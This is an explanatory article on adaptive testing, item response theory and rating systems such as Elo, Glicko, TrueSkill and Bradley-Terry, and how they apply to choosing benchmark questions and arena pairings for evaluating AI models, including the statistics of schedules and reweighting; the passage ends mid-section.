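# Adaptive testing, rating systems and matchmaking in AI evaluation

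## How adaptive tests and rating systems choose the next question or opponent

An adaptive test chooses each new question based on the examinee's previous answers. A rating system scores competitors based on match results and updates the scores as new results come in. Nursing boards in the United States use an adaptive test to license candidates, and chess federations and online games use ratings. People who evaluate AI models have borrowed from both to decide which questions to give a model and which two models to compare. The usual practice in both is to pick a close contest, either a question the examinee has about an even chance of answering correctly or an opponent of about the same strength.

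Adaptive testing appeals to AI evaluators mostly because it cuts costs. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models*, tested 38 language models on a bank of 2,815 medical exam questions. On average, a full run took 6.85 hours and 1.77 million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) per model, while an adaptive run took 8.4 minutes and about 30,000 tokens. They put the cost per model at roughly $1,475 for a full run and less than $5 for an adaptive one. The $1,475 figure looks too high, since it implies a price of more than $800 per million tokens, so the time and token counts are safer to rely on.

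Evaluators learn very little from much of a full run, in which a model answers every question in a test. A strong model passes the easy questions, a weak one fails the hard ones, and the evaluator could have predicted nearly all of those results. The same is true of an arena, a platform that ranks AI models from people's votes on pairs of their answers. Each vote takes a person's time and two model answers, yet the result is seldom surprising when the best model is paired with the worst.

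### The chance of passing an item

To pick out the questions worth asking, an evaluator needs a way to predict answers. Item response theory supplies it: a family of models that give the chance of passing an item (one question or task) from the examinee's ability and the item's properties. The simplest is the Rasch, or one-parameter, model. It has one number for the examinee, the ability θ, and one for the item, the difficulty b:

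P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of passing depends only on the gap between the two numbers. It is one half when they are equal, 73% when the examinee is one unit above the item, and 98% when the examinee is four units above it.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

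An examinee whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5. Setting a to 1 for every item gives the Rasch model. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* (Engicht, Bee and Koch, 2026) starts from a four-parameter formula, which adds a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for careless slips, and derives the simpler models by fixing some of the parameters.

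These models all assume that the items measure a single ability. They also assume local independence, which means that for a given ability, passing one item doesn't change the probability of passing another. Two questions about the same paragraph can easily violate local independence.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test needs item difficulties in advance. These come from calibration, which estimates each item's properties from the answers of earlier examinees. NCSBN (2012), the council of state boards behind the American nursing exam (NCLEX), described a pool of 1,700 to 2,000 items, each of which hundreds of candidates had already answered as an unscored trial question. When the test is for language models, the earlier examinees can be other language models. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) set each item's difficulty to log((1 − p)/p),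 where p is the average score of their calibration models on that item. An item with an average score of 0.8 gets a difficulty of −1.39, and one with an average of 0.5 gets 0. They also removed items on which weaker models tended to beat stronger ones.

After that, the test starts with a provisional estimate of ability and picks the unused item expected to give the most information about ability at that estimate. It records the answer, updates the estimate and checks whether to stop. It repeats these steps with new items until it stops.

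Where an adaptive test starts is partly a matter of taste. The designer can begin from the average examinee, an earlier test result or a random "icebreaker" item. A starting assumption about ability also makes it easier to estimate. After a single correct answer, the ability that best fits the data is infinite, because a correct answer becomes more probable as ability rises. A Bayesian test avoids this by assuming beforehand that abilities follow a bell curve around a middle value.

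Take the Rasch model, and suppose that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable ability after any set of answers is then the value of θ that solves

θ = sum over the items of (x − P)

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the chance of passing at that same θ. The estimate equals the running total of the surprises. Three steps go like this:

- The estimate starts at 0, so the test picks an item of difficulty 0. The examinee passes. The equation becomes θ = 1 − P, and the solution is 0.40. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, falls from 1 to 0.90.
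- The test moves to an item of difficulty 0.4, and the examinee passes again. At the new solution the two surprises are 0.32 and 0.42, so the estimate rises to 0.74. The standard error is now 0.83.
- The closest unused item has difficulty 0.7. The examinee fails it. The surprises come to 0.39 + 0.49 − 0.44, which puts the estimate back at 0.44, with a standard error of 0.76.

NCSBN (2022) explains the nursing exam with a similar first step, in which one right answer raises the ability estimate from 0 to about 0.5, with a very wide interval around it. Three answers do not narrow the interval by much. In the example above, ability could easily lie anywhere between −0.3 and 1.2, but the test has already stopped using items whose difficulty is far from the examinee's estimated ability.

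When to stop depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants a score of a given precision, the test can end once the standard error drops below a threshold. Zheng and colleagues used 0.316, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.90. A licensing exam only needs to determine whether the candidate passes. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the nursing exam usually ends when there is 95% certainty that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. Candidates close to the standard continue to the maximum length, and a separate rule covers those who run out of time. Balkır and colleagues wanted only to rank several models, so their procedure stops once it can distinguish each model from its neighbours in the ranking with a chosen confidence. If the budget runs out first, it reports a tie.

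Real tests have further constraints that rule out items they would otherwise pick. Engicht and colleagues describe exposure control, which keeps a few highly informative items from appearing in everyone's test, and content balancing, which keeps the mix of topics steady.

### From questions to matches

Ratings begin from the same kind of formula, with a second competitor where the item was. In the Bradley-Terry model each competitor i has a score s, and

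P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The Elo rating, which the International Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted in 1970, is this model on another scale with a rule for updating attached. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, sets out both parts. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

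and after the game A's new rating is R_A + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The constant K is the most that one game can move a rating.

Suppose A has a rating of 1600 and B one of 1500, and K is 20 for both. A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, A gains 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 points and B loses 7.2. If B wins, B gains 12.8 points and A loses 12.8. If they draw, A loses 2.8 points to B, because A's score of 0.5 is below the expected 0.64. Leaving draws aside, A's gains and losses cancel on average if the ratings are right. If the ratings are wrong, one player gains points on average, which moves the ratings toward the right values.

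FIDE (2023) sets K at 40 for new players until they have completed 30 games, at 20 for most players below 2400, and at 10 for players who have reached 2400. Its printed table of expected scores differs slightly from the formula, giving 0.92 instead of 0.91 for a 400-point lead. The table treats any lead above 735 points as a certain win. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing an opponent rated 1900. The grandmaster's rating stays the same after a win, because the win was already expected, but falls by 5 points after a draw and 10 after a loss.

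*Keeping Elo alive* (Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis, 2025) describes online learning systems that treat an item as the student's opponent, so a correct answer counts as a win for the student and a loss for the item. After each answer, the system computes the expected result P from the Rasch formula, adds K(x − P) to the student's rating, where x is the actual result, and subtracts the same amount from the item's. If a student rated 0.4 correctly answers an item rated 0.4 and K is 0.3, the student's rating rises to 0.55 and the item's falls to 0.25.

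The Rasch and Bradley-Terry models therefore have the same form, a logistic function of the difference between two numbers. One unit on the Rasch scale is about 174 Elo points. Both lessons and mistakes in choosing items can carry over to choosing opponents. But the plain Bradley-Terry model has no counterpart to item discrimination, so the same gap in score means the same odds whoever is playing.

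Elo updates ratings one game at a time, so the order of the games affects the result. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, better than AI models, since a fixed version of a model does not improve with practice. Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena, launched with Elo ratings in 2023 and found them unstable. No setting of K kept the ratings steady while still letting new models climb quickly. In December 2023 it switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the whole history of votes at once, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The new scores were close to the old averages, and their error margins better reflected how precisely the votes determined the scores.

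### Ratings with a margin of error

Plain Elo has no such margins. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls it the system's fundamental weakness that it treats every rating as equally precise. His earlier system, Glicko, which he published as *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (1999), gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, or RD, that measures how uncertain the rating is. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, restates the formulas. After a period of play the new deviation is

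RD′ = 1 / √(1/RD² + 1/d²)

where 1/d² stands for the information in the games just played. It grows with every game, and it grows most when the result was hard to predict. Without play the deviation creeps back up. Each period the system replaces RD by √(RD² + c²), where c is a constant, up to a ceiling of 350.

The rating deviation (RD) also determines how far a result moves the rating. If a player rated 1500 with an RD of 200 beats an opponent rated 1500 with an RD of 30, the winner gains 86 points and their RD falls to 174. If the winner's RD was 50, they gain 7 points and their RD barely changes. Beating an opponent of uncertain strength is weaker evidence, so if the opponent's RD had been 300, the winner with an RD of 200 would have gained 71 points instead of 86. With c set to 30 for illustration, an RD of 50 grows to about 107 after ten periods without a game. Glicko-2 also responds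 to sudden changes of form. When results differ sharply from what a player's rating predicts, the uncertainty rises and the rating moves faster.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for Xbox Live, extends the idea to games with more than two players. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe each player's skill by a mean and a variance, take a team's performance to be the sum of its members' performances, and treat a draw as two performances within a small margin of each other. The system can then infer something about each member from the team's finishing place. A newcomer starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3. The public leaderboard shows the mean minus three standard deviations, so newcomers appear at zero and climb as their standard deviations shrink.

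### Scoring a match and arranging one

The Elo and Glicko formulas take a pair of players and a result and return new ratings. A separate matchmaking rule chooses the pair. This separation is easy to miss because the same organisation often supplies both the rating formula and the matchmaking rule.

Chess has separate rules for rating players and for pairing them. FIDE's rating regulations cover whatever games the players have played. In the Swiss system, a common tournament format, FIDE's pairing rules never pair the same two players twice, and they generally match players who have the same number of points in the tournament so far, which are separate from their ratings. Everyone starts with zero points, so a master can meet a novice in the first round. Games tend to get closer in later rounds, but the Elo update is the same throughout.

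Herbrich and colleagues give TrueSkill a separate formula for matchmaking. It defines the quality of a match as the chance of a draw, relative to the highest chance possible. Quality falls as the players' mean skill estimates move apart and as either player's skill becomes less certain. Two newcomers with identical means score only 0.45 out of 1, whereas two long-established equals score close to 1. They remark that good matchmaking and informative matchmaking have the same goal, since both aim for unpredictable outcomes. Much of the case for close matching depends on that remark, but it is less obvious than it sounds, because the formula gives a mediocre score to a pair of newcomers, about whom the system has most to learn.

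Adaptive tests also separate the estimator, which turns answers into an ability estimate, from the selection rule, which picks the items. A tester can change one while keeping the other. Zheng and colleagues compared their adaptive rule with random selection from the same calibrated bank, which isolates the effect of the selection rule. The name "Elo" doesn't specify how a leaderboard pairs opponents, since the same formula can be used with random pairing, pairing of closely rated players, or opponents the players chose themselves.

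### Benchmarks and arenas

These methods apply to AI evaluation in two main settings. The first is a benchmark, where the evaluator has a fixed set of questions and a way of marking the answers, such as an answer key or a numerical score for a summary or translation. If calibration has gone well, the only unknown is the ability of the model under test. But calibration takes substantial work. Balkır and colleagues ran 21 models on every item of their benchmarks, and they estimate that adaptive testing saves enough work to make up for calibrating a dataset after about 70 further model evaluations. A laboratory that tests every intermediate version of its models can reach that number easily, but someone who wants to compare four models once can't justify the method unless another party has published the question difficulties.

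An arena has no question list or answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a battle in which a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes do not count towards the ranking if the voter can already see the names, and that the platform draws a new pair after every vote.

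By January 2024 the platform had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. An even spread would have given each of the 1,225 possible pairs about 200 votes, but Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on models of similar performance, where the order was least certain. They designed a sampling rule that favours the pairs whose error margins another vote would shrink most. The policy has since changed, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes the chance of drawing a public model as typically uniform, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking. Arena reweights the votes when it computes scores, which in the original paper meant dividing each vote by the probability that the platform would choose that pair.

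For adaptive selection, benchmarks and arenas differ most in how much the evaluator has established before the test begins. A benchmark item already has a recorded difficulty, while an arena opponent has only a score estimated from the same stream of votes as every other model's. An error in one model's score therefore spreads to the models it meets, and a rule that pairs models with close scores has to rely on those same imperfect estimates. The pool of opponents also keeps changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records additions to at least one leaderboard on each of October 22, 23 and 24, 2026.

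The platform also doesn't control the prompts. It can choose which two models to compare, but a visitor may ask something so simple that both answer perfectly, even when one model is much stronger, and the vote then depends on tone or layout. A benchmark designer would consider this an easy item and skip it for strong examinees.

The arena does have one advantage, because two models can meet thousands of times, each time on a new prompt. A model can usefully answer a given benchmark item only once or a few times, so the selection rule may run out of items hard enough for a very strong model.

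## What the mathematics of information says about close matches

The case for close contests rests on Fisher information, which measures how much an evaluator can expect one answer or match to make an estimate more precise. A single trial is most informative when the contest is even. But evaluators usually run more than one trial, and when matches link many competitors, a schedule made up of the most informative individual matches can be a poor one.

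### A single question or match

Suppose an examinee has a chance p of passing a Rasch item, and let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of the probability of the actual answer is

x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)

If the assumed ability rises a little, this quantity changes at the rate x − p, which is the "surprise" that moved the estimate in the three-item example above. A steep slope means that the answer fits one ability much better than a neighbouring one. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. The slope is 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, so the average is

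p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The information, p(1 − p), is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. In the two-parameter model, the discrimination a multiplies the slope, so the information becomes a²p(1 − p).

Information adds up over independent trials. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) states that no unbiased estimate of an ability can have a variance below one divided by the total information. With enough answers, the usual estimates come close to that limit. The stopping threshold that Zheng and colleagues used, a standard error of 0.316, therefore requires a total information of about 10. Without a starting assumption about ability, reaching that total takes at least 40 Rasch items, even if every item matches the examinee perfectly.

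The same formula covers a match against an opponent whose score the evaluator already knows.

| Elo gap | Favourite's chance of winning | Information | Matches needed to equal one even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 57% | 0.245 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 1.09 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 85% | 0.128 | 1.95 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 3.03 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 25.5 |

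A match gives the most information when the two ratings are equal, but the information falls slowly at first as the gap widens. A gap of 114 points reduces it by only a tenth, and a gap of 306 points reduces it by half. A matchmaker who already finds opponents within 100 points would save at most 8% of the matches by finding equally rated ones, so the large savings come from avoiding very uneven matches.

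When examinees can guess, an item is most informative if they pass it more than half the time. On a four-option multiple-choice item, an examinee who knows nothing still passes a quarter of the time. This raises the most informative pass rate from 50% to 68% and lowers the maximum information for an item with a = 1 from 0.25 to 0.155.

Graded scores can reverse the rule. Balkır and colleagues, who adapt adaptive testing to scores between 0 and 1, derive a formula with an extra term that grows as the expected score moves away from one half. When discrimination is below about 1.4, this term dominates, and very easy and very hard items are the most informative. This happened for one of their nine combinations of dataset and metric. They left the term out of their selection rule because it made the test unstable on that dataset.

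### Sharp items and wrong estimates

The formula squares discrimination, so discrimination can matter more than difficulty. The next table shows how the information from one item depends on its discrimination and on the distance between its difficulty and the examinee's ability.

| Discrimination a | On target | 1 unit off | 2 units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
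| 2 | 1.000 | 0.420 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.000 | 0.283 | 0.005 |

An item with discrimination a = 2 provides 0.42 units of information when its difficulty is one unit, or 174 Elo points, from the examinee's ability. An item with a = 1 provides only 0.25 even when its difficulty matches the examinee's ability exactly, and the a = 2 item remains more informative until it is 1.3 units off. A test that selects items by difficulty alone will therefore pass over some of its most informative questions.

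Arena prompts also vary in how well they separate models. *DualEval* (2026) scores both benchmark questions and arena prompts by how much information they are expected to give about the models' abilities, so an evaluator can compare the two directly.

The information from a sharp item falls fastest as its difficulty moves away from the test-taker's ability, and early in a test the two are often far apart. The selection rule can only calculate information at the current estimate of ability. After two correct answers in the three-item example, that estimate had a standard error of 0.83, so it would be off by more than one unit nearly one time in four. If the estimate is two units too high, an item with a = 4 and a difficulty equal to the estimate has a calculated information of 4.0 but actually provides 0.005. An item of the same difficulty with a = 1 would provide about twenty times as much.

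The mistake corrects itself, because an examinee who gets questions that are far too hard will fail them and the estimate will fall. But each correction uses up a question, which matters in a test of 20 items. One safeguard is to average an item's information over all the abilities that are still plausible. Another is to save the sharpest items until the estimate has settled.

### From a match to a schedule

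Opponents in an arena have no known scores, so each battle gives evidence only about the gap between two models. The rest of the ranking has to be inferred by combining battles.

Take six models whose true scores lie 100 Elo points apart, and an arena with N battles to spend. If only neighbours meet, each of the five neighbouring pairs gets N/5 battles. Each battle carries information of 0.230, so the variance of one adjacent gap, in squared log-odds, is

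1 / (0.230 × N/5) = 21.7/N

The gap between top and bottom is the sum of the five adjacent gaps. Their errors are independent, so the variances add up to 5 × 21.7/N = 108.5/N.

If all 15 pairs meet equally often instead, many of the battles are lopsided, and the average information per battle drops from 0.230 to 0.165. The variance of the gap between the third and fourth models is about 25.5/N, slightly higher than with the neighbours-only schedule. But the variance of the top-to-bottom gap falls by more than half, to about 42.9/N. With 1,000 battles, the standard errors for the middle gap and the top-to-bottom gap are 26 and 57 Elo points when only neighbours meet, and 28 and 36 when all pairs do.

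Some schedules fall in between. The last three columns of the table below give variances that must be divided by N. The final column is the sum of the variances of all six scores when their average is fixed at zero.

| Which models meet, equally often | Information per battle | Third to fourth | First to sixth | All six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 0.230 | 21.7 | 108.5 | 126.6 |
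| Up to two places apart | 0.209 | 19.3 | 61.5 | 82.0 |
| Up to three places apart | 0.189 | 20.5 | 50.2 | 76.2 |
| All pairs | 0.165 | 25.5 | 42.9 | 79.2 |

The schedule with the most informative battles has by far the largest total error. It doesn't even give the best estimate of the middle gap, between the third and fourth models. When models up to two places apart can meet, these two both play the second and the fifth, and the results against those shared opponents add evidence about the gap.

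### Errors add along a chain

The comparison graph, in which each point is a model and each link joins two models that have met, explains these numbers. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) relates the error in the score gap between two models to the resistance between their points in an electrical circuit. Each link's conductance is proportional to its number of battles times the information per battle. Resistances add along a single chain of links. Separate routes between the same two points conduct in parallel, which lowers the total resistance.

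The neighbours-only schedule is one long chain. When all pairs meet, the direct battles between top and bottom are few and lopsided, and alone would give a variance of 298/N. Adding the four routes that each pass through one middle model reduces it to 46.5/N, and longer routes reduce it further to 42.9/N.

Lopsided battles can even be the best choice. An evaluator who wanted only the gap between the top and bottom models should run all N battles between those two, although the favourite would win 95% of them. The variance of the estimated gap would be 19.8/N, less than a fifth of what the chain gives for the same number of battles. Comparing the two through a model halfway between them becomes more efficient only when the gap exceeds about 580 points.

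Above all, the graph has to be connected. If two groups of models never meet, no number of battles inside the groups can place one group relative to the other. A few links may not be enough either. Chen restates a classical condition for the best-fitting scores to be finite and unique. However one divides the models into two groups, some model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. Suppose the only link between two groups is a pair 800 points apart that has met 100 times. The weaker model has a 37% chance of never having won, in which case the best-fitting gap between the groups is infinite. An arena that retires a model may also remove the only link between two groups.

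The disadvantage of comparing models in a chain grows with the number of models. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) bounds the total squared error in the scores, up to constant factors, for different comparison graphs. With a fixed number of comparisons, ten times as many models means about a hundred times the error when all pairs meet, but at least a thousand times the error in a chain. Two large groups joined by a single link do as badly as a chain.

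A star, in which one central model meets all the others, does as well as the full set of pairs by the same measure. But the constant factors matter in a small arena. If the third of the six models meets each of the others equally often, the total variance is 114/N, which is better than the neighbours-only chain, which also uses five pairs, but much worse than matching every pair. With the star, the gap between the fifth and sixth models also has a variance of 66/N, three times the chain's.

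A matchmaker does not have to pair every model with every other. Chen finds that when only nearby models can meet, it is enough to allow matches between models up to about the square root of the number of models apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 models, that is roughly ten places in either direction. If matches can span more than that, comparing two models at opposite ends is nearly as easy as comparing neighbours.

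*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by computing the total variance directly. Its platform ranks models from battles inside consumer apps and pairs models whose scores lie within a set window of each other. For 100 models spread over 1,000 Elo points, the total variance is U-shaped in the width of that window, because a narrow window leaves the graph poorly connected and a wide one wastes battles on predictable results. To avoid isolating a model that has too few competitors within the window, the algorithm pairs it with the nearest ones, however far away they are.

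College football has the same problem, since teams play most of their games inside their own conference. Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, studied the 2011–12 season of the top American college division and proposed schedules that would have made the ranking more informative with the same number of games, mainly by including more games between conferences. Their method repeatedly adds a game between two teams at opposite ends of the network's weakest connection. If each team has played only its neighbours in the ranking, the first game added is between the top and bottom teams. Because they treat every game as equally noisy, their method ignores the fact that mismatches are less informative, and an arena that copied it would schedule too many of them.

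### Scoring a whole schedule

A schedule produces many scores at once, so its information is a matrix, and evaluators must choose which summary of that matrix to improve. An A-optimal design minimizes the sum of the scores' variances. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the joint uncertainty region. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) explains that, when ranking language models, evaluators can use A-optimality to get small error margins for each model separately, or D-optimality to get low uncertainty about all the scores together.

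The two criteria can disagree. Among the four schedules for six models, the best under A-optimality lets models up to three places apart meet, while the best under D-optimality stops at two places. The criteria also rank the two extreme schedules differently. The neighbours-only chain has a determinant about 10% higher than the all-pairs schedule, but also a much larger total variance. This is possible because a region of uncertainty can have a small volume and still be very long in one direction. In the chain, moving along that direction stretches or shrinks the whole ladder of scores.

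The disagreement over the extremes matters less than it seems. With six models, the determinant grows with the fifth power of the number of battles, so a schedule with a 10% larger determinant saves less than 2% of the battles. Under A-optimality, the chain would need 60% more battles to match the all-pairs schedule. An evaluator who plans to publish a score and an error margin for each model has good reason to prefer A-optimality.

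*The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) works out when D-optimality favours a chain, in which models meet only their neighbours in the ranking. It proves that any D-optimal schedule using the fewest possible pairs must be a chain. Its conditions imply that, for evenly spaced models, a chain is D-optimal when neighbours are at least 184 Elo points apart. When the gaps are smaller, models two places apart are close enough in strength that the D-optimal schedule also includes some battles between them.

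Such a schedule is only locally optimal, which means that the best design depends on the scores the evaluator is trying to estimate. Kahle and colleagues suggest starting with a screening experiment. An arena can keep recalculating the design as votes arrive, and *Fewer Battles, More Gain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes selecting pairs of AI models this way, using either criterion.

The same distinction applies to benchmarks that measure several abilities, such as mathematics and reading. Krumdick and colleagues point out that the question with the most total information may then no longer be the one that reduces the variance most, because earlier questions may already have provided the same information. Their rule instead picks the question that most reduces the variance of the predicted results on a chosen set of target benchmarks.

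*Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (Glickman and Jensen, 2005) presents a method for pairing competitors that uses what the organiser already believes about their strengths. The method starts with a probability distribution over those strengths and calculates how much each possible match is expected to change it. It measures the change as the Kullback–Leibler information gained between the distribution before the match and the one after.

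This criterion favors both even odds and uncertainty about the players' scores. Suppose two established models have equal scores, each with a standard error of 20 Elo points. A battle between them gains about one-thirtieth as much information as a battle between one of them and a newcomer whose estimated score is 200 points away, with a standard error of 200. TrueSkill's match-quality score would rank the first battle higher.

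In a tournament round each player can have only one opponent, so choosing the most informative match first can reduce the total information from the round. If A against B would yield 10 units of information, C against D would yield 1, and A against C and B against D would yield 7 each, then choosing the best single match first gives a total of 11, while the other pairing gives 14. Glickman and Jensen find the best total with a standard algorithm for matching points in a graph. In simulations their method did better than random and Swiss pairing in tournaments of at least 16 rounds, which is longer than most real Swiss events.

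### How the goal changes the allocation

A- and D-optimal designs treat all models alike. Many evaluations have a narrower purpose, which changes the best way to use the battles or questions.

Nearly all the effort in producing a full ranking goes to separating near-ties. Getting a 95% margin of error no wider than the gap itself takes about 50 direct battles between two models 100 points apart, about 1,160 at 20 points, and about 4,600 at 10 points. The ranking procedure of Balkır and colleagues accordingly looks at the models whose order is still unsettled and next tests the one whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most per unit of cost. Matching close competitors makes most sense for this goal, but an evaluator who also wants to know how far apart the strongest and weakest models are will need some battles between models with larger rating gaps.

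Taking cost into account can considerably change which questions are chosen. Krumdick and colleagues found that an average question from one table-debugging task cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question on world religions. If questions are selected by their information divided by their expected number of tokens, several cheap, slightly less informative questions will often be chosen over one ideal question.

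Finding the single best model is a different problem. In the six-model example, an evaluator who already knew the top two models could run every battle between them and measure their gap with a variance of 4.3/N, compared with 21.7/N under the neighbours-only schedule and 30.6/N under the all-pairs schedule. In practice, the evaluator first has to find the contenders, and might drop a strong model too soon if it has an unlucky start.

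*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the case where people score the models' outputs one at a time. The researchers weight each model by how much its correct placement matters, and prove that its best share of the effort is proportional to the square root of its weight. If the weight is one over the square of the model's rank, the share is proportional to one over the rank. Out of 600 evaluations of six models, the leader would get 245 and the last model 41. With equal weights, the best allocation is an even split.

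Their proof assumes equally noisy scores and ignores the distances between models, so a leader that is far ahead would keep receiving evaluations that no longer change anything. Zouhar and colleagues therefore propose another rule, which picks the model whose next score is most likely to improve confidence in the ranking. Each run starts by testing all the models on a few items. They also prove that the estimated ranking eventually becomes correct if every model has at least some fixed chance of being selected at each step, which prevents unlucky early scores from permanently excluding a good model.

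Choosing a shortlist of the top k models depends on the boundary between place k and place k + 1. To pick the best three of six, an evaluator should concentrate on comparing the third and fourth models, and can leave the order of the first two unsettled. If the shortlist must also be in the right order, more of the effort should go to the models higher in the table.

When examinees are judged against a pass mark instead of each other, the number of items each one needs depends only on their distance from the mark. At a 95% confidence level, an examinee two units from the mark needs roughly 4 well-targeted Rasch items, one half a unit away needs about 60, and one a tenth of a unit away needs about 1,500. The nursing exam's rule of giving the longest tests to borderline candidates follows from this arithmetic.

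When a test's purpose is to decide pass or fail, the best questions also change, and matching an item's difficulty to the candidate's ability is no longer the best rule. Suppose a candidate is two units above the pass mark. A matched item has a success rate of 50% for that candidate and 12% for someone exactly at the mark, a difference of 38 percentage points. An item at the pass mark also gives a difference of 38 points, while one halfway between gives 73% against 27%, or 46 points. For borderline candidates, the three difficulties are nearly the same.

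Some evaluations have no single ranking to recover. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) addresses arenas with several objectives, where the goal is to find the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

### What the formulas take for granted

All these calculations assume that the measurement model is true. The Bradley-Terry variances describe the random error that would remain if each win probability depended only on a difference of scores and every vote were independent. They leave out any error in the model itself. Suppose battles between neighbours overstate each gap by 10 points. The top-to-bottom gap in the six-model chain would then be 50 points too wide, and more battles would not shrink that error. Whether real votes fit the model is an empirical question, and if they don't, the resulting bias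 can change a ranking.

Efficient schedules also make such errors harder to notice. A neighbours-only schedule for six models produces five win rates, which the evaluator uses to estimate five score gaps. As long as no pair is completely one-sided, some set of scores will fit those win rates exactly, even if the Bradley-Terry model is badly wrong. Matching all pairs produces 15 win rates for the same five gaps, and the ten extra win rates let the evaluator check how well the Bradley-Terry model fits.

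## What adaptive selection does to the validity of a ranking

If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of pairs changes the scores as well as their error margins, and collecting more votes doesn't remove this effect. Changing an arena's matchmaking rule can therefore reorder its ranking even if the models and voters stay the same.

### How the schedule changes the scores

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) found such cycles of preference in stored votes on AI models.

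A Bradley-Terry fit finds the scores at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If the three pairs meet equally often, every model wins half its battles and all three tie. Now suppose the platform runs 1,000 battles and assigns 80% of them to A against B and 10% to each of the other pairs. A wins 480 battles against B and 40 against C, or 520 in total. The fit puts A about 29 Elo points above C and B about 29 below C. Those scores predict that A wins about 58% of its battles against B and 54% against C, which gives the same total of 466 + 54 = 520 wins. The fit therefore ranks A above C, even though C wins 60% of their battles.

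B would rank first if 80% of the battles were B against C, and C would rank first if 80% were C against A. A platform with these three models could therefore rank any of them first by choosing how often each pair plays. If A and C were never paired, the fit would place A 141 points above C and match the two observed win rates perfectly.

The order can also change without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. If each pair has the same number of battles, B wins more battles overall and finishes 38 points above A, even though A wins both of its pairings. If 80% of the battles are between A and B, A finishes about 5 points above B.

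An evaluator therefore has to define the target before choosing a schedule. Chiang and colleagues defined it as the Bradley-Terry scores that fit best when every pair has equal weight. This definition is a convention. The target it sets does not change when the platform changes its matchmaking, but it still depends on which models are in the arena. In the last example, removing C would put A 14 points above B.

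### Reweighting the votes

To estimate the equal-weight target from an unequal schedule, Chiang and colleagues choose the scores that minimise

sum over battles of (1/q) × [−x log p − (1 − x) log(1 − p)]

Here x is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, p is its chance of winning implied by the scores, and q is the probability that the platform would choose that pair. The part in square brackets is the usual measure of misfit for a Bradley-Terry model, and the factor 1/q is new.

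In the cycle example, each vote on A against B gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and every other vote gets a weight of 10. Out of 1,000 battles, the 800 votes on A against B have a total weight of 1,000, and so do the 100 votes on each other pair, so the three models tie again.

Reweighting works only if every pair has some chance of meeting. If A and C never meet, there are no votes between them to scale up, and reweighting the other votes can't reveal that C usually beats A. For the usual error margin formulas to hold, Chiang and colleagues also require each pair's selection probability to stay above a fixed positive level and to converge over time.

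Rare pairs also make the scores noisier, because each of their few votes gets a large weight. The next table shows the standard error of two score gaps, in Elo points, after 10,000 battles among three equally strong models. The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly here, so the unweighted fit is also valid.

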